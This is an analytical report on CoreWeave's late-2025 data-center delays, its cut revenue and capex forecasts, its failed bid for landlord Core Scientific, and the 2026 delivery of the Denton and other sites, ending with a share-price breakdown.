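# CoreWeave's 2025 data-center delays and lowered revenue guidance

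## How CoreWeave turns leased buildings into revenue

CoreWeave is an American company that rents out computing power for artificial intelligence. On 10 November 2025 it reported record quarterly revenue of $1.4 billion, 134% more than a year earlier, but lowered its forecasts for the full year. On CoreWeave's *Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), executives blamed an outside data-center developer that had fallen behind schedule, which they declined to name. The customer waiting for the space had agreed to take it later and keep the contract at its full value, so CoreWeave expected to earn the same amount, starting later.

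CoreWeave was founded in 2017 and launched its cloud service in 2020. Its revenue grew from $16 million in 2022 to $1.9 billion in 2024, according to its *Prospectus*, filed in March 2025 for its initial public offering. It is the largest of the neoclouds, companies that mainly rent out AI chips, unlike large general cloud providers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which sell computing of every kind. CoreWeave rents out graphics processing units (GPUs) made by Nvidia to customers including OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. Bisnow, a property news publisher, reported in *Data Center Delays Trigger Sell-Off Of AI Cloud Firm CoreWeave* that the company owns almost none of its data-center infrastructure.

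### From signed contract to first revenue

Long-term contracts brought in 96% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024. Under these take-or-pay contracts, a customer reserves GPUs, typically for two to five years, at a fixed hourly price per GPU, and pays for them whether or not it uses them. The customer usually prepays part of the contract at signing. Across active contracts, these prepayments have averaged 15% to 25% of total contract value, and CoreWeave generally credits them against the final months' bills.

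CoreWeave houses the chips in leased data-center buildings known as powered shells, which have an electricity supply in place and are ready for the tenant's computing equipment. On top of rent, it pays its share of property tax, insurance, maintenance, water and power. Older data centers are often unsuitable because dense racks of AI chips need liquid cooling and heavier power distribution, so CoreWeave works with the owners to modify their buildings.

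CoreWeave sometimes leases data-center capacity before it has a customer for it. In November 2025, it had contracted with developers for more than a gigawatt of capacity that it had not yet sold. But chief executive Michael Intrator told analysts that the company does not sign a customer until it has the data center, power, chips and financing "spoken for". This means it can sign customers before a data center is finished.

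CoreWeave generally orders chips when it signs a customer, to avoid buying hardware without demand for it, and pays its suppliers on delivery. It borrows much of the money through delayed-draw term loans. The lender commits a sum in advance and CoreWeave draws on it as it builds, with the equipment and the customer's promised payments as collateral. By the end of 2024, it had lined up $9.9 billion in such commitments. Interest on all its debt came to $311 million in the third quarter of 2025, more than its adjusted operating income of $217 million. CoreWeave's adjusted operating income is its operating profit before interest and tax, excluding items such as stock-based pay.

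Installation typically takes about three months. Until it ends, CoreWeave records the equipment on its balance sheet as construction in progress, the line for infrastructure it has acquired but not yet put into service. Capital expenditure, or capex, ordinarily means spending on long-lived equipment, but CoreWeave counts equipment as capex only when it enters service. Its capex figure therefore excludes chips waiting in a warehouse. Once installation is complete, the contract goes live and CoreWeave begins to recognize revenue, spread evenly over the term. It bills the customer monthly in arrears.

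Revenue from a contract therefore starts only when the last step is finished. For example, a hypothetical contract worth $1 billion over four years would bring in about $62 million a quarter. If the building is three months late, CoreWeave loses about $62 million of that year's revenue, even if the customer is ready and the chips have arrived. The contract total is still $1 billion if the customer also extends the end date by three months. During the delay, CoreWeave owes interest on whatever it has already borrowed, and data-center costs can begin before the revenue does.

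The take-or-pay clause protects CoreWeave when a customer leaves chips idle, but it is little help when a building is late, because CoreWeave has then failed to supply the service. CoreWeave's agreement with OpenAI, worth up to about $11.9 billion as of March 2025, made OpenAI's payments subject to delivery and availability of the service.

The slowest step can change over time. In its prospectus, CoreWeave called access to power a major bottleneck for AI. By November, Intrator said there was plenty of power, and would be for a couple of years, but a shortage of powered shells.

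### The company's size in September 2025

CoreWeave describes its size with two measures of electrical capacity. Active power is the capacity of the sites it already operates. It was about 590 megawatts (MW) at the end of September 2025, up from about 360 MW nine months earlier and 10 MW at the end of 2022. Contracted power is all the capacity CoreWeave has secured, including sites that developers have not yet delivered, and it was 2,900 MW at the end of September 2025. Roughly four-fifths of contracted power was therefore not yet active, and Intrator expected the overwhelming majority of the total to be in service within 12 to 24 months.

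CoreWeave's revenue backlog, the revenue it expects from signed contracts but has not yet earned, was $55.6 billion. This was almost double the June figure and about forty times the company's revenue for the quarter. CoreWeave had enough demand, but it was exposed to execution risk, the risk that a company with signed customers fails to deliver on time or at the planned cost.

Executives pointed out that no data-center provider accounted for more than about 20% of contracted power. That is fair reassurance over the life of the portfolio, but it is less reassuring in any one quarter, because the 20% is a share of the full 2.9 gigawatts, most of which was not due yet. Intrator made much the same point when he told analysts that a single step of 200 or 300 MW is material for a company running 590 MW. He expected the problem to shrink as the portfolio grew.

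### Core Scientific: landlord and takeover target

Journalists later tied the delay to a site in Denton, Texas, belonging to Core Scientific, one of CoreWeave's landlords. Core Scientific, based in Austin, built its business on bitcoin mining, which means running large numbers of computers to earn newly issued bitcoin. Mining takes a great deal of electricity, and a miner's power connections are useful to anyone who wants to house AI chips. From 2019 to 2022 the company hosted thousands of CoreWeave's GPUs, according to Fierce Network's *Core Scientific provide infrastructure for CoreWeave computing*. In March 2024 the two companies signed a contract for a 16 MW data center in Austin, followed by a first set of 12-year contracts for about 200 MW.

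Core Scientific, which Dow Jones' *CoreWeave's Staggering Fall From Market Grace Highlights AI Bubble Fears* (2025) describes as a former crypto-mining company, still earned $57.4 million of its $81.1 million in revenue from mining for itself in the third quarter of 2025, and only $15.0 million from housing other companies' equipment (Core Scientific, 2025). It was converting most of its sites, largely with money from its tenant, CoreWeave. CoreWeave did not run the construction, but it funded $196.4 million of the $244.5 million that Core Scientific spent on capital projects that quarter. Under most of the contracts, CoreWeave advances up to $1.5 million per megawatt of building costs and gets it back through credits against its monthly fees, according to Core Scientific's *Fourth Quarter Fiscal 2024 Earnings Presentation* (2025).

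In February 2025 an extension at Denton brought CoreWeave's leases with Core Scientific to about 590 MW across six sites, from which Core Scientific expected $10.2 billion over the 12-year terms. CoreWeave gave the same 590 MW figure in November, while Bisnow reported 840 MW for the same leases. The 590 MW is "critical IT load", the power available to the computing equipment. The larger figure is gross capacity, which also includes power for cooling and other building systems. Core Scientific put the gross capacity at about 800 MW in February. By July CoreWeave put it at about 840 MW in a footnote to its takeover announcement, evidently the figure Bisnow used. The extra 40 MW may just be a revised estimate.

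CoreWeave leased about 590 MW from Core Scientific, which coincidentally matches the roughly 590 MW of active power it had across working sites from all its landlords. The Core Scientific space was due for delivery between 2025 and 2027, and most of it was evidently not yet earning rent. Core Scientific expected about $850 million a year from the full set of contracts, but its third-quarter hosting revenue was $15.0 million, about 7% of the quarterly equivalent. The leases make up about 20% of CoreWeave's 2.9 gigawatts of contracted power. If both companies count megawatts the same way, that put Core Scientific at the ceiling CoreWeave's executives described.

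On 7 July 2025 CoreWeave (2025) announced that it would buy its landlord, Core Scientific, for 0.1235 of a CoreWeave share per Core Scientific share, which valued Core Scientific at about $9.0 billion. CoreWeave expected the purchase to eliminate more than $10 billion of lease costs over 12 years, essentially the rent that Core Scientific was counting on as income. It also expected cheaper finance for construction, since a company that owns its sites can borrow against them, and it wanted control of the power. The purchase would have brought about 1.3 gigawatts of gross capacity, including some 500 megawatts still used for mining, with room for another gigawatt.

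Core Scientific's shareholders had to approve the sale to CoreWeave, and the hedge fund Two Seas Capital set out to block it. Two Seas was the largest active shareholder, according to The Block's *Core Scientific's largest active shareholder opposes $9 billion sale to CoreWeave* (2025), and held more than 6% of the company, according to Hedgeweek's *Two Seas Capital threatens proxy fight over CoreWeave–Core Scientific deal*. In an open letter in August, it called the valuation inadequate. It also objected to an all-stock payment at a fixed ratio, because the offer's value would rise and fall with CoreWeave's volatile share price until the deal closed. Sina Toussi, the fund's founder, later told Dow Jones that the deal made sense for CoreWeave because it would have lowered the cost of borrowing for new data centers. He objected that Core Scientific's owners were getting too little for it.

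By the day of the vote, 30 October, investors had come to agree with him. The closing moves reported in Bloomberg's *Core Scientific Investors Spurn CoreWeave Takeover in Vote* (2025) imply that CoreWeave traded at about $140 before the result. That made its offer worth roughly $17.30 per Core Scientific share, while those shares traded near $20.80. Firms that advise shareholders on how to vote had also said that the bid undervalued the company. The proposal did not get enough votes, and Core Scientific terminated the agreement. CoreWeave (2025) said that the partnership would continue. Eleven days later, on the earnings call, Intrator said that the shareholders had wanted a price CoreWeave would not pay, and that losing the deal did not hold back its growth.

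Ownership probably would not have spared CoreWeave a late building, at least in 2025. The companies had expected to close the deal in the fourth quarter, and by then any site due that quarter would have been either nearly ready or already late.

### The warnings in the prospectus

CoreWeave warned prospective shareholders in its March prospectus that "we do not control the operation of these third-party facilities", a sentence Bisnow highlighted in its coverage. It added that providers could fail to meet their obligations, and that converting a building for AI equipment could be slow and expensive and might not work. CoreWeave had already run short of power for a customer's project at least once. It also warned that delays in making capacity available could damage customer relationships and reduce forecast sales, and it listed late delivery to customers because of "data center lead times"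 among the many factors that might make its quarterly results fluctuate.

So CoreWeave had disclosed in March each step by which a late building could lead to a missed forecast, but readers had to connect the steps themselves. In the passage on data-center providers, it wrote far more about problems in working buildings, such as fires, floods, outages and break-ins, than about buildings that are not ready. It also described all of this as possible, without estimating how much revenue a single late site might cost.

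CoreWeave told investors in its prospectus that owning data centers would give it more control over delivery dates and should lower its running costs, but would require much higher spending up front. It also warned that it had limited experience developing data centers and that its own projects could face unexpected delays. By November it had begun two, in Kenilworth, New Jersey, and Lancaster, Pennsylvania. Intrator described them as an addition to leasing and said CoreWeave still needed outside developers to grow as fast as it wanted.

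## What CoreWeave cut in November 2025, and how a late building caused it

On 10 November 2025, CoreWeave lowered four of its forecasts for the year. Three months earlier, on the *Q2 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), chief financial officer Nitin Agrawal had raised the company's revenue guidance (its public forecast) for the second quarter in a row, but left the guidance for adjusted operating income and capex unchanged.

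| Forecast for 2025 | August 2025 | November 2025 | Change at midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $5.15–5.35 billion | $5.05–5.15 billion | −$150 million (−3%) |
| Adjusted operating income | $800–830 million | $690–720 million | −$110 million (−13%) |
| Capex | $20–23 billion | $12–14 billion | −$8.5 billion (−40%) |
| Active power at year-end | over 900 MW | over 850 MW | −50 MW (−6%), comparing the minimums |

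The new revenue forecast was still higher than the $4.9–5.1 billion CoreWeave had expected before August. Bisnow put the revenue cut at "more than $200M", but the bottom of the forecast range fell by $100 million, the top by $200 million and the midpoint by $150 million.

All of the shortfall had to come in the fourth quarter, where it was a larger share of revenue than it was for the full year. CoreWeave (2025) reported revenue of $3.56 billion for the first nine months. Subtracting that from the old and new annual forecasts shows that the fourth-quarter forecast fell from $1.59–1.79 billion to $1.49–1.59 billion, a 9% drop at the midpoint.

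The cut to CoreWeave's full-year forecast understates how much its fourth-quarter outlook fell, because the third quarter was better than expected. Third-quarter revenue was $1.36 billion, above the $1.26–1.30 billion CoreWeave had forecast in August. The midpoints of its August forecasts for the third quarter and the full year implied fourth-quarter revenue of about $1.78 billion. By November it expected about $1.54 billion, a drop of roughly $235 million, or 13%. By the same calculation, expected fourth-quarter adjusted operating income fell by more than half, from about $280 million to about $127 million.

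### Why the cuts differed so much in size

Agrawal confirmed to an analyst that delays at a single data-center provider caused the 40% capex cut. The same delays reduced revenue by only 3%, mainly because CoreWeave records capex all at once and revenue day by day.

CoreWeave calculates capex as the increase in its property and equipment, before depreciation, minus the increase in construction in progress. Suppose $1 billion of equipment was due to enter service in mid-December but is delayed until early January. Capex for the year falls by the whole $1 billion, while CoreWeave loses only about two weeks of revenue from that equipment that year.

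CoreWeave's 2025 plan was especially vulnerable to a delay like this because so much was due at the end of the year. The August forecasts implied that more than 60% of the year's capex would fall in the fourth quarter. Active power was about 470 MW at the end of June, so CoreWeave had to add more than 400 MW in six months. On the August call, Intrator said the company had always known the growth would come late in the year and that he was "very comfortable" with it. He also named powered shells as the industry's main choke point.

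CoreWeave added only 120 MW in the third quarter, and the delay was already affecting its accounts. It had expected capex of $2.9–3.4 billion for the quarter but recorded $1.9 billion. Construction in progress, which is not included in that capex figure, rose by $2.8 billion to $6.9 billion. Property and equipment therefore grew by about $4.7 billion before depreciation, well over twice the recorded capex. Agrawal called the rise in construction in progress "a direct result" of the delay. Some of the rise would probably have happened anyway, because capex was only $1.0–1.5 billion below forecast and a company planning a very large fourth quarter has to stock up on equipment beforehand.

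CoreWeave cut its forecast for active power much less than its capex forecast because a site's power comes first. Intrator explained in August that CoreWeave records the capex after the power becomes available, and revenue follows. A site that gets its power in December can count toward active power at year-end even if most of its equipment enters service in January.

CoreWeave may have expected to end the year with about 150 MW of sites that had power but were not yet fully equipped. Its August forecasts implied about $21.5 billion of capex for about 540 MW of new active power over the year, or $40 million per megawatt. At that rate, the $8.5 billion capex cut corresponds to a little over 200 MW of equipment, roughly 150 MW more than the 50 MW CoreWeave cut from its power forecast. This estimate is rough because it is inferred from company-wide totals, and the cost per megawatt varies between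 sites.

Adjusted operating income fell by a larger percentage than revenue because costs did not fall proportionally. On CoreWeave's *CRWV Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), Agrawal said that when a powered shell arrives, the company starts paying for the lease and power and depreciating the equipment. It earns nothing from the site during the fit-out, which takes one to two months on average. By the third month the site typically brings in revenue, and its contribution margin, the share of revenue left after the site's own costs, settles at around 25%.

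A building that arrives near the end of a quarter can therefore reduce that quarter's profit more than one that does not arrive at all. At a 25% margin, losing $150 million of revenue along with all the costs of earning it would have reduced profit by only about $40 million, but CoreWeave cut its profit forecast by $110 million. Most of the difference was probably costs that continued, or began, without revenue to cover them. In November, Agrawal warned that very large deployments in the fourth quarter would lower the margin because data-center costs begin before revenue.

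The delay helped third-quarter results. Adjusted operating income was $217 million, above the forecast of $160–190 million, and Agrawal listed late data-center deliveries among the reasons, since CoreWeave had not yet begun to pay for the buildings. Some of the third quarter's gain therefore came from costs that moved to the fourth quarter.

### The rescheduled contract

The delay reduced CoreWeave's 2025 revenue but not its backlog, because the customer waiting for the space accepted a later expiry date along with the later delivery. This mattered because CoreWeave defines its revenue backlog as subject to "delivery and availability of service requirements". A customer that insisted on the original dates might have had grounds to pay less or leave, depending on its contract. Intrator presented the agreement as a sign of the customer's confidence in CoreWeave. The customer may also have lacked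 alternatives, since he said the whole industry was short of finished buildings. Executives did not mention giving the customer a discount or other compensation.

The delay cost CoreWeave money even though the contract kept its total value, because payments that arrive later are worth less. At an interest rate of 8%, a three-month delay lowers the present value of the payments by about 2%, or a little under $20 million on a $1 billion contract.

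CoreWeave also loses time at the end of the contract, because the first customer keeps the chips for three months past the planned end date, when CoreWeave could have rented them to someone else. Those months may be valuable. Intrator told analysts that one customer with more than 10,000 of Nvidia's older H100 chips had renewed two quarters early, at a price within 5% of the original. If CoreWeave can keep renting out older chips at close to their original price, a one-quarter delay at the start of a contract loses it nearly a full quarter of income over the life of the equipment. The loss is smaller if rental prices for older chips fall quickly, but the backlog is unaffected in either case.

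### The cost of equipment that waits

Idle equipment also ties up money. CoreWeave's construction in progress rose by $2.8 billion in the third quarter. Financing that much equipment at 8% a year, for example, would cost $224 million a year, or about $56 million a quarter. That is about 25% of CoreWeave's third-quarter adjusted operating income, although that measure excludes interest.

The 8% rate is close to what CoreWeave was paying to borrow. It issued bonds at 9.0% in July 2025, and its equipment loans charged 4 percentage points over SOFR, a benchmark interest rate that was then a little above 4%. But $56 million probably overstates the cost of the delay, because some of the equipment would have been waiting even without it, and CoreWeave had not yet paid for all of the equipment. It spent $3.3 billion in cash on property and equipment in the third quarter, compared with the $4.7 billion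 increase on its books.

The interest might not appear as an expense right away either. Under US accounting rules, a company generally capitalizes interest while it is getting an asset ready for use, meaning it adds the interest to the asset's cost. It then expenses that interest gradually through depreciation after the asset enters service. The company normally has to stop capitalizing if work on the asset stops, but the rules make an exception for interruptions imposed from outside, and a developer's delay could qualify. The treatment depends largely on whether a finished server in storage counts as ready for use or as part of an unfinished cluster. Capitalizing the interest does not reduce the cash CoreWeave owes its lenders.

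CoreWeave's interest expense for the third quarter was $311 million, below the $350–390 million it had forecast in August. Capitalized interest or borrowing later than planned could explain part of the gap, but Agrawal did not say which.

### How the forecasts turned out

Intrator said in November that the "overwhelming majority" of the delay should be resolved in the first quarter of 2026. Agrawal expected most of the postponed capex to fall in the same quarter. The 2025 results come from CoreWeave (2026), and the early 2026 results from its first-quarter release, CoreWeave (2026), except for capex, which Agrawal gave on the earnings call.

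| Measure | November forecast for 2025 | Result for 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $5.05–5.15 billion | $5.13 billion | $2.08 billion |
| Adjusted operating income | $690–720 million | $666 million | $21 million |
| Capex | $12–14 billion | not stated in the release | $6.8 billion |
| Active power at end of period | over 850 MW | over 850 MW | over 1,000 MW |

CoreWeave's 2025 revenue finished near the top of the lowered range, $19 million below the bottom of the old range. The company also met its lowered forecast for active power, adding about 260 MW in the fourth quarter, more than twice what it added in the third.

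Adjusted operating income was $88 million in the fourth quarter, $24 million below even the lowered range. That was 6% of revenue, down from 16% in the third quarter. Revenue was slightly above the middle of the forecast, so the miss came from costs. The most likely cause is the cost of new sites that were not yet earning, which Agrawal had warned about, though the release does not break down the costs.

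The February release lists $10.3 billion of cash payments for property and equipment. This differs from capex because it leaves out equipment that CoreWeave had received but not paid for, and includes payments for equipment not yet in service. The balance sheet shows that property and equipment, after adding back depreciation, grew by about $21 billion in 2025, including almost $11 billion in the fourth quarter. This total combines capex with the growth in construction in progress. If capex was within its forecast range, construction in progress must have grown by $7–9 billion over the year. That fits Agrawal's statement that most of the 40% cut to the capex forecast would reappear as construction in progress.

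The first quarter of 2026 is broadly consistent with the promised recovery. Revenue rose by $506 million from the previous quarter, after a rise of $207 million in the fourth quarter of 2025, and active power passed one gigawatt. Capex was $6.8 billion. Even if all of it had gone to postponed equipment, it would have covered only 80% of the $8.5 billion that CoreWeave had cut from its 2025 forecast, so either some of that equipment entered service in December or some was still waiting in April. Construction in progress was roughly unchanged over the quarter, so new equipment arrived about as fast as CoreWeave put earlier deliveries into service. These totals don't show the effect of the late space separately, and it made up only part of CoreWeave's growth.

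Profit did not recover with revenue. Adjusted operating income fell to $21 million in the first quarter of 2026, while interest expense rose to $536 million. Agrawal attributed the low margin to timing and called the quarter the low point. On that view, the costs of opening new sites were obscuring the profits from existing ones. This is plausible for a company that had more than doubled its revenue in a year, but outsiders can't easily check it while CoreWeave keeps opening sites at this pace.

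CoreWeave's 2026 forecast again depended heavily on the end of the year. The company expected adjusted operating income of $900 million to $1.1 billion for the full year, but only $30–90 million in the second quarter. It would have to earn about nine-tenths of the year's total in the second half, when a late building would again leave little time to catch up.

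## Which developer and sites were late, and when they were delivered

CoreWeave's executives did not name the late developer on the November 2025 call, but the evidence strongly suggests it was Core Scientific. Journalists traced the delay to the company's campus in Denton, Texas. Core Scientific's own figures imply it ended the year with less than half the capacity it had planned to have ready for CoreWeave. It is less clear how many of its other sites were late.

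### What CoreWeave's executives said

Intrator first blamed "a third-party data center developer who is behind schedule", according to CoreWeave's transcript. JPMorgan analyst Mark Murphy asked whether the delay involved Core Scientific. Intrator said he would not discuss any specific provider. He added that it didn't really matter which one it was, because the whole industry had the same problem.

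His description of the delay then changed. He told a Citigroup analyst that it concerned infrastructure from "a single provider". He told the next analyst, from Wells Fargo, that there was "a problem at one data center" and that this data center would catch up. Later, a Jefferies analyst asked Agrawal to confirm that the capex cut did not assume delays across the board. Agrawal agreed and attributed the delays to "a single provider". The two descriptions are not equivalent, because one provider can be late at several sites.

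Dow Jones, which publishes The Wall Street Journal, later reported that Agrawal had quickly corrected an inaccurate statement by Intrator. In the transcript, however, Intrator said "single provider" before he said "one data center", and Agrawal was answering a different question and did not mention Intrator's remark.

Intrator repeated the narrower version in a CNBC interview the next day. He said the quarter had gone as planned "except for one delay at a singular data center", then changed this to a single provider (CNBC, *CoreWeave CEO responds to data center delays as stock plunges*). According to Dow Jones, he corrected himself only after the host, Jim Cramer, prompted him. Cramer said that, judging by the numbers, several places were involved, all connected to Core Scientific, and noted delays in Texas, Oklahoma and North Carolina. Intrator answered that the two companies had worked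 together for a long time, but did not directly confirm that Core Scientific was the provider.

By then, multiple analysts believed that Core Scientific was the late developer, Bisnow reported. The research firm SemiAnalysis later wrote that its model of data-center construction had shown Core Scientific's delays before CoreWeave announced its results.

### Why Denton was late

Heavy rain and wind in the summer of 2025 kept contractors from pouring concrete at Denton and delayed the project by about 60 days, people familiar with the matter told Dow Jones. The completion date for a cluster of about 260 MW, which CoreWeave planned to rent to OpenAI, slipped by several months. Dow Jones also found in filings that revised designs had caused further delays at some of the data centers a partner was building for CoreWeave in Texas and elsewhere.

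The 60-day figure and the detail about concrete come from unnamed sources, but Core Scientific had itself disclosed weather delays in August. Sixty lost days don't fully explain a delay of several months. The redesigns or knock-on effects, such as having to rebook contractors, could account for the rest, but Dow Jones did not say how much each cause contributed.

Wang (2025), in *Summer weather delayed CoreWeave Denton site as company sheds $33B*, wrote that an "alleged transformer fire" at Denton may also have caused delays. Wang gave no source for the fire, so it is unconfirmed.

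Matt Brown, Core Scientific's chief operating officer, said on a March 2026 call that Nvidia's chips changed several times during the 12 to 18 months it takes to build a data center (MarketBeat, *Core Scientific Q4 2025 Earnings Report*, 2026). Core Scientific began its first data center for CoreWeave planning for H100 chips. It then had to adapt to Nvidia's Grace Blackwell systems, first a version that links 36 GPUs and then one that links 72, and finally to the newer GB300 platform. The new chips had higher power densities and needed different cooling, so Core Scientific altered the data halls, the rooms that house the computers, during construction.

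Brown did not blame CoreWeave for these changes, but CoreWeave had chosen the chips. Intrator said on the November call that CoreWeave was "once again being first to market" with the GB300. A tenant that wants each new chip first is more likely to need late changes to its landlord's buildings. CoreWeave's choice of equipment may therefore have caused some of the delay it attributed to its developer.

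It is also unclear whether Core Scientific owed CoreWeave anything for being late. According to Quartr's *Core Scientific (CORZ) Investor Update summary* (2025), Core Scientific described the leases in October 2025 as fixed-price, take-or-pay contracts that the customer could not end unilaterally. Those terms protect the landlord once a building is ready, but they do not establish who pays for a delay.

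Core Scientific lost rent because of the delays. It expected the leases to bring in roughly $1.4 million a year per megawatt, so being 130 MW behind would cost it about $16 million a month.

### Core Scientific's warnings and its year-end target

Core Scientific had been disclosing delays since February 2025, when it postponed some construction to make "design enhancements to further optimize GPU performance", as Dow Jones reported. Wallstreetcn's *The "narrative shift" of American AI data centers* (2025) reports that Core Scientific moved one project's completion from 2025 to early 2026, and identifies the project as probably Denton. Core Scientific and CoreWeave also enlarged the Denton contract in February, so some of the extra time may have been for a bigger project. Core Scientific's warning about the weather came in August, the month CoreWeave raised its revenue guidance.

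In its third-quarter report, filed on 24 October, Core Scientific kept its ambitious target of having 250 MW online for CoreWeave by the end of the year, according to Blockspace's *Core Scientific releases Q3 2025 earnings, reports 45% boost to AI revenue* (2025). Analysts could not question executives about the plan that day, because Core Scientific held no earnings call while the takeover was pending. Shareholders then rejected the takeover, and on 30 October, 11 days before CoreWeave cut its forecasts, Core Scientific told investors that it was on track for 250 MW of billable capacity by year-end.

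The target already looked doubtful. Core Scientific distinguishes energized capacity, which has electricity, from billable capacity, on which CoreWeave pays rent. Brown said the testing between these two stages can take roughly 90 days. On 30 October, Core Scientific had energized a little over 120 MW at Denton and Marble, its site in North Carolina. To reach 250 MW of billable capacity, it would have had to energize and test most of the remainder in two months.

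At the end of December, Denton had 67 MW of billable capacity and Marble had 36 MW. If the 16 MW data center in Austin was fully in use, the total was about 120 MW, 130 MW short of the target. In March, Brown said that Core Scientific had energized 213 MW by year-end and had missed its 250 MW goal by one data hall. But the October target, as Quartr summarized it, was for billable capacity.

These figures are the best evidence that Core Scientific was the unnamed developer. The landlord accounted for about a fifth of CoreWeave's contracted power and was 130 MW behind. If Agrawal was right that only one provider was responsible, it was almost certainly Core Scientific. The shortfall also roughly fits CoreWeave's cuts. CoreWeave lowered its forecast for active power by 50 MW, while Core Scientific was 37 MW short on energized capacity. The capex cut corresponded to a little over 200 MW of equipment,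 by a rough estimate.

Core Scientific's chief executive, Adam Sullivan, complained in November about companies that wait until the last moment to announce delays. He said that when one listed company discloses a delay early and its partner does not, the market gets confused and loses confidence. He did not discuss specific projects. Core Scientific had warned of delays in February and August, which supports his complaint, but it had also told investors less than two weeks before CoreWeave's announcement that it was on track.

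Sullivan also called many AI data-center timelines "unrealistic" unless the developer had already secured skilled contractors and equipment with long delivery times, such as generators.

### Whether Denton had already cost CoreWeave business

Delays at Denton may have begun well before the summer storms. On 24 November 2025, Anissa Gardizy reported in The Information's *AI Infrastructure* series that delays were causing disputes between data-center companies. According to Wallstreetcn's summary of the dispute, insiders said Microsoft had reduced some of its contracts with CoreWeave eight months earlier because of delays at Denton. OpenAI then signed a $12 billion contract for servers there.

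The Financial Times had already reported that Microsoft dropped some agreements with CoreWeave over delivery problems and missed deadlines, according to TipRanks' *Microsoft backs away from some CoreWeave commitments, FT reports*. The newspaper also relied on unnamed sources, one of whom said Microsoft's decision was unrelated to a broader change in its data-center plans.

Semafor's *Microsoft chose not to exercise $12 billion Coreweave option* (2025) gave a different account, in which Microsoft declined an option to buy more capacity and OpenAI took the contract instead. Semafor treated the decision as a sign that big technology companies were trimming their AI budgets. The reports appear to describe at least partly the same events, because the dates and sums are similar. The explanations can both be true, since a customer that wants to spend less has more reason to act on missed deadlines.

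If the insiders were right about Denton, CoreWeave knew by the spring of 2025 that it could lose business because of delays there. That would be relevant to the later shareholder lawsuit, but the claim comes from unnamed sources.

### When the space arrived

The table shows Core Scientific's progress at the five projects it was building for CoreWeave. Together with Austin, they account for almost all of the 590 MW CoreWeave had leased. Brown gave the figures up to March 2026 on the March call.

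| Project | Planned capacity | Billable at end of 2025 | Status on 2 March 2026 | Full delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denton, Texas | 262 MW | 67 MW | about 130 MW billable | by early July 2026 |
| Marble, North Carolina | 65 MW | 36 MW | 36 MW billable, last hall in testing | by 6 May 2026 |
| Muskogee, Oklahoma | 70 MW | none | energized, in testing | forecast for second quarter of 2026 |
| Dalton, Georgia, phase one | 30 MW | none | energized, in testing | by 6 May 2026 |
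| Dalton, Georgia, phase two | 145 MW | none | under construction | forecast for early 2027 |

Core Scientific had delivered 243 MW of billable capacity by 6 May 2026, Brown said on its *CORZ Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). It was still slightly below its December target more than four months after the deadline. If the missing space was Core Scientific's shortfall against that target, Intrator's forecast of a first-quarter recovery was only a little too optimistic.

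Core Scientific's revenue from housing other companies' equipment also shows that much of the space arrived over the winter. That revenue was $77.5 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to TheEnergyMag's *Core Scientific Reveals $232M Texas Acquisition, Sold 2,385 Bitcoin to Fund AI* (2026), about five times what it was two quarters earlier.

The evidence of a delay is strongest for **Denton**. TheEnergyMag's *CoreWeave Deploys 16,000 GPUs at Delayed Texas Data Center for OpenAI* cites internal CoreWeave messages, reviewed by The Information, that described "a few racks delivered" as of November and more than 16,000 GPUs installed by the end of December. CoreWeave brought more than 2,000 GPUs online in one day. The messages also described the work as "under intense spotlight" and mentioned setbacks from partners.

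The 16,000 GPUs CoreWeave had installed at Denton by the end of December were roughly a sixth of what the full campus would hold. Brown said in March that about 130 MW there supported more than 50,000 GPUs. At that ratio, the planned 262 MW would support about 100,000.

On the November call, CoreWeave executives did not name the customer that had accepted later dates, although TheEnergyMag wrote that they had identified it as OpenAI. It was probably OpenAI, since CoreWeave intended the Denton site for OpenAI.

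*CoreWeave Denton TX* (2026), a dated history of the site that the research group Epoch AI compiled from satellite images and company statements, puts the first 8 MW in operation at the end of May 2025. That seems to conflict with the messages about only "a few racks" in November, unless they referred to the newer buildings. Epoch AI estimates that Denton had 131 MW running in early March 2026 and all 262 MW by 3 July, when it could see no further construction. Most of the megawatt figures come from Core Scientific, but the images are independent evidence that the buildings were finished. An eighth building could add 20 MW by mid-2027.

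Core Scientific finished the Marble, North Carolina site later than the first half of Denton, but the evidence that Marble was behind schedule is weaker. Cramer named North Carolina, and the design changes affected sites outside Texas, but the detailed reporting on storms and lost days concerns Denton. Marble's delivery is well documented. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Marble NC* (2026) shows 36 MW in March and the full 65 MW by 6 May, in line with Core Scientific's March forecast. Epoch AI considers OpenAI the likely user of Denton but calls the suggestion that it uses Marble speculative.

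The main evidence for a delay at Muskogee, Oklahoma, is Cramer's remark. Core Scientific said in March that it was on track to deliver the site in the second quarter, but it had probably not handed over any billable capacity there by 6 May. Marble, Dalton's first phase and Austin account for about 111 MW of the 243 MW total, and the remaining 132 MW is almost exactly what Denton alone had in March. Core Scientific expected its total to reach 450 MW next, which is roughly the capacity of every site except Dalton's second phase, so it was evidently counting on Muskogee and the rest of Denton.

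There is little sign that the projects in Dalton, Georgia, contributed much to CoreWeave's 2025 shortfall. The first phase is only 30 MW, and Core Scientific had handed it over by 6 May. The second is much larger and is due in early 2027, but Core Scientific had already given that date for completing the whole CoreWeave contract in October 2025, before CoreWeave announced any delay.

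## How investors reacted, and what the delay showed about execution risk

CoreWeave's shares fell 16.3% after the company announced the delay, from $105.61 at the close on 10 November 2025 to $88.39 the next day. Core Scientific's shares fell about 10% that day, although CoreWeave had not named it. By 16 December, CoreWeave's shares were at $69.50, half their price on 29 October. The table divides that fall into five periods, using closing prices from Bleichmar Fonti & Auld's *CoreWeave, Inc. (CRWV) Class Action Lawsuit*, a page by a law firm that represents investors.

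| Period | Closing price, start to end | Change | Share of the total fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 October (takeover vote fails) | $139.93 to $131.06 | −6.3% | 13% |
| 31 October to 10 November | $131.06 to $105.61 | −19.4% | 36% |
| 11 November (first trading after the announcement) | $105.61 to $88.39 | −16.3% | 24% |
| 12 November to 15 December | $88.39 to $72.35 | −18.1% | 23% |
| 16 December (first trading after Dow Jones' article on Denton) | $72.35 to $69.50 | −3.9% | 4% |

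### How much of the fall came from the delay

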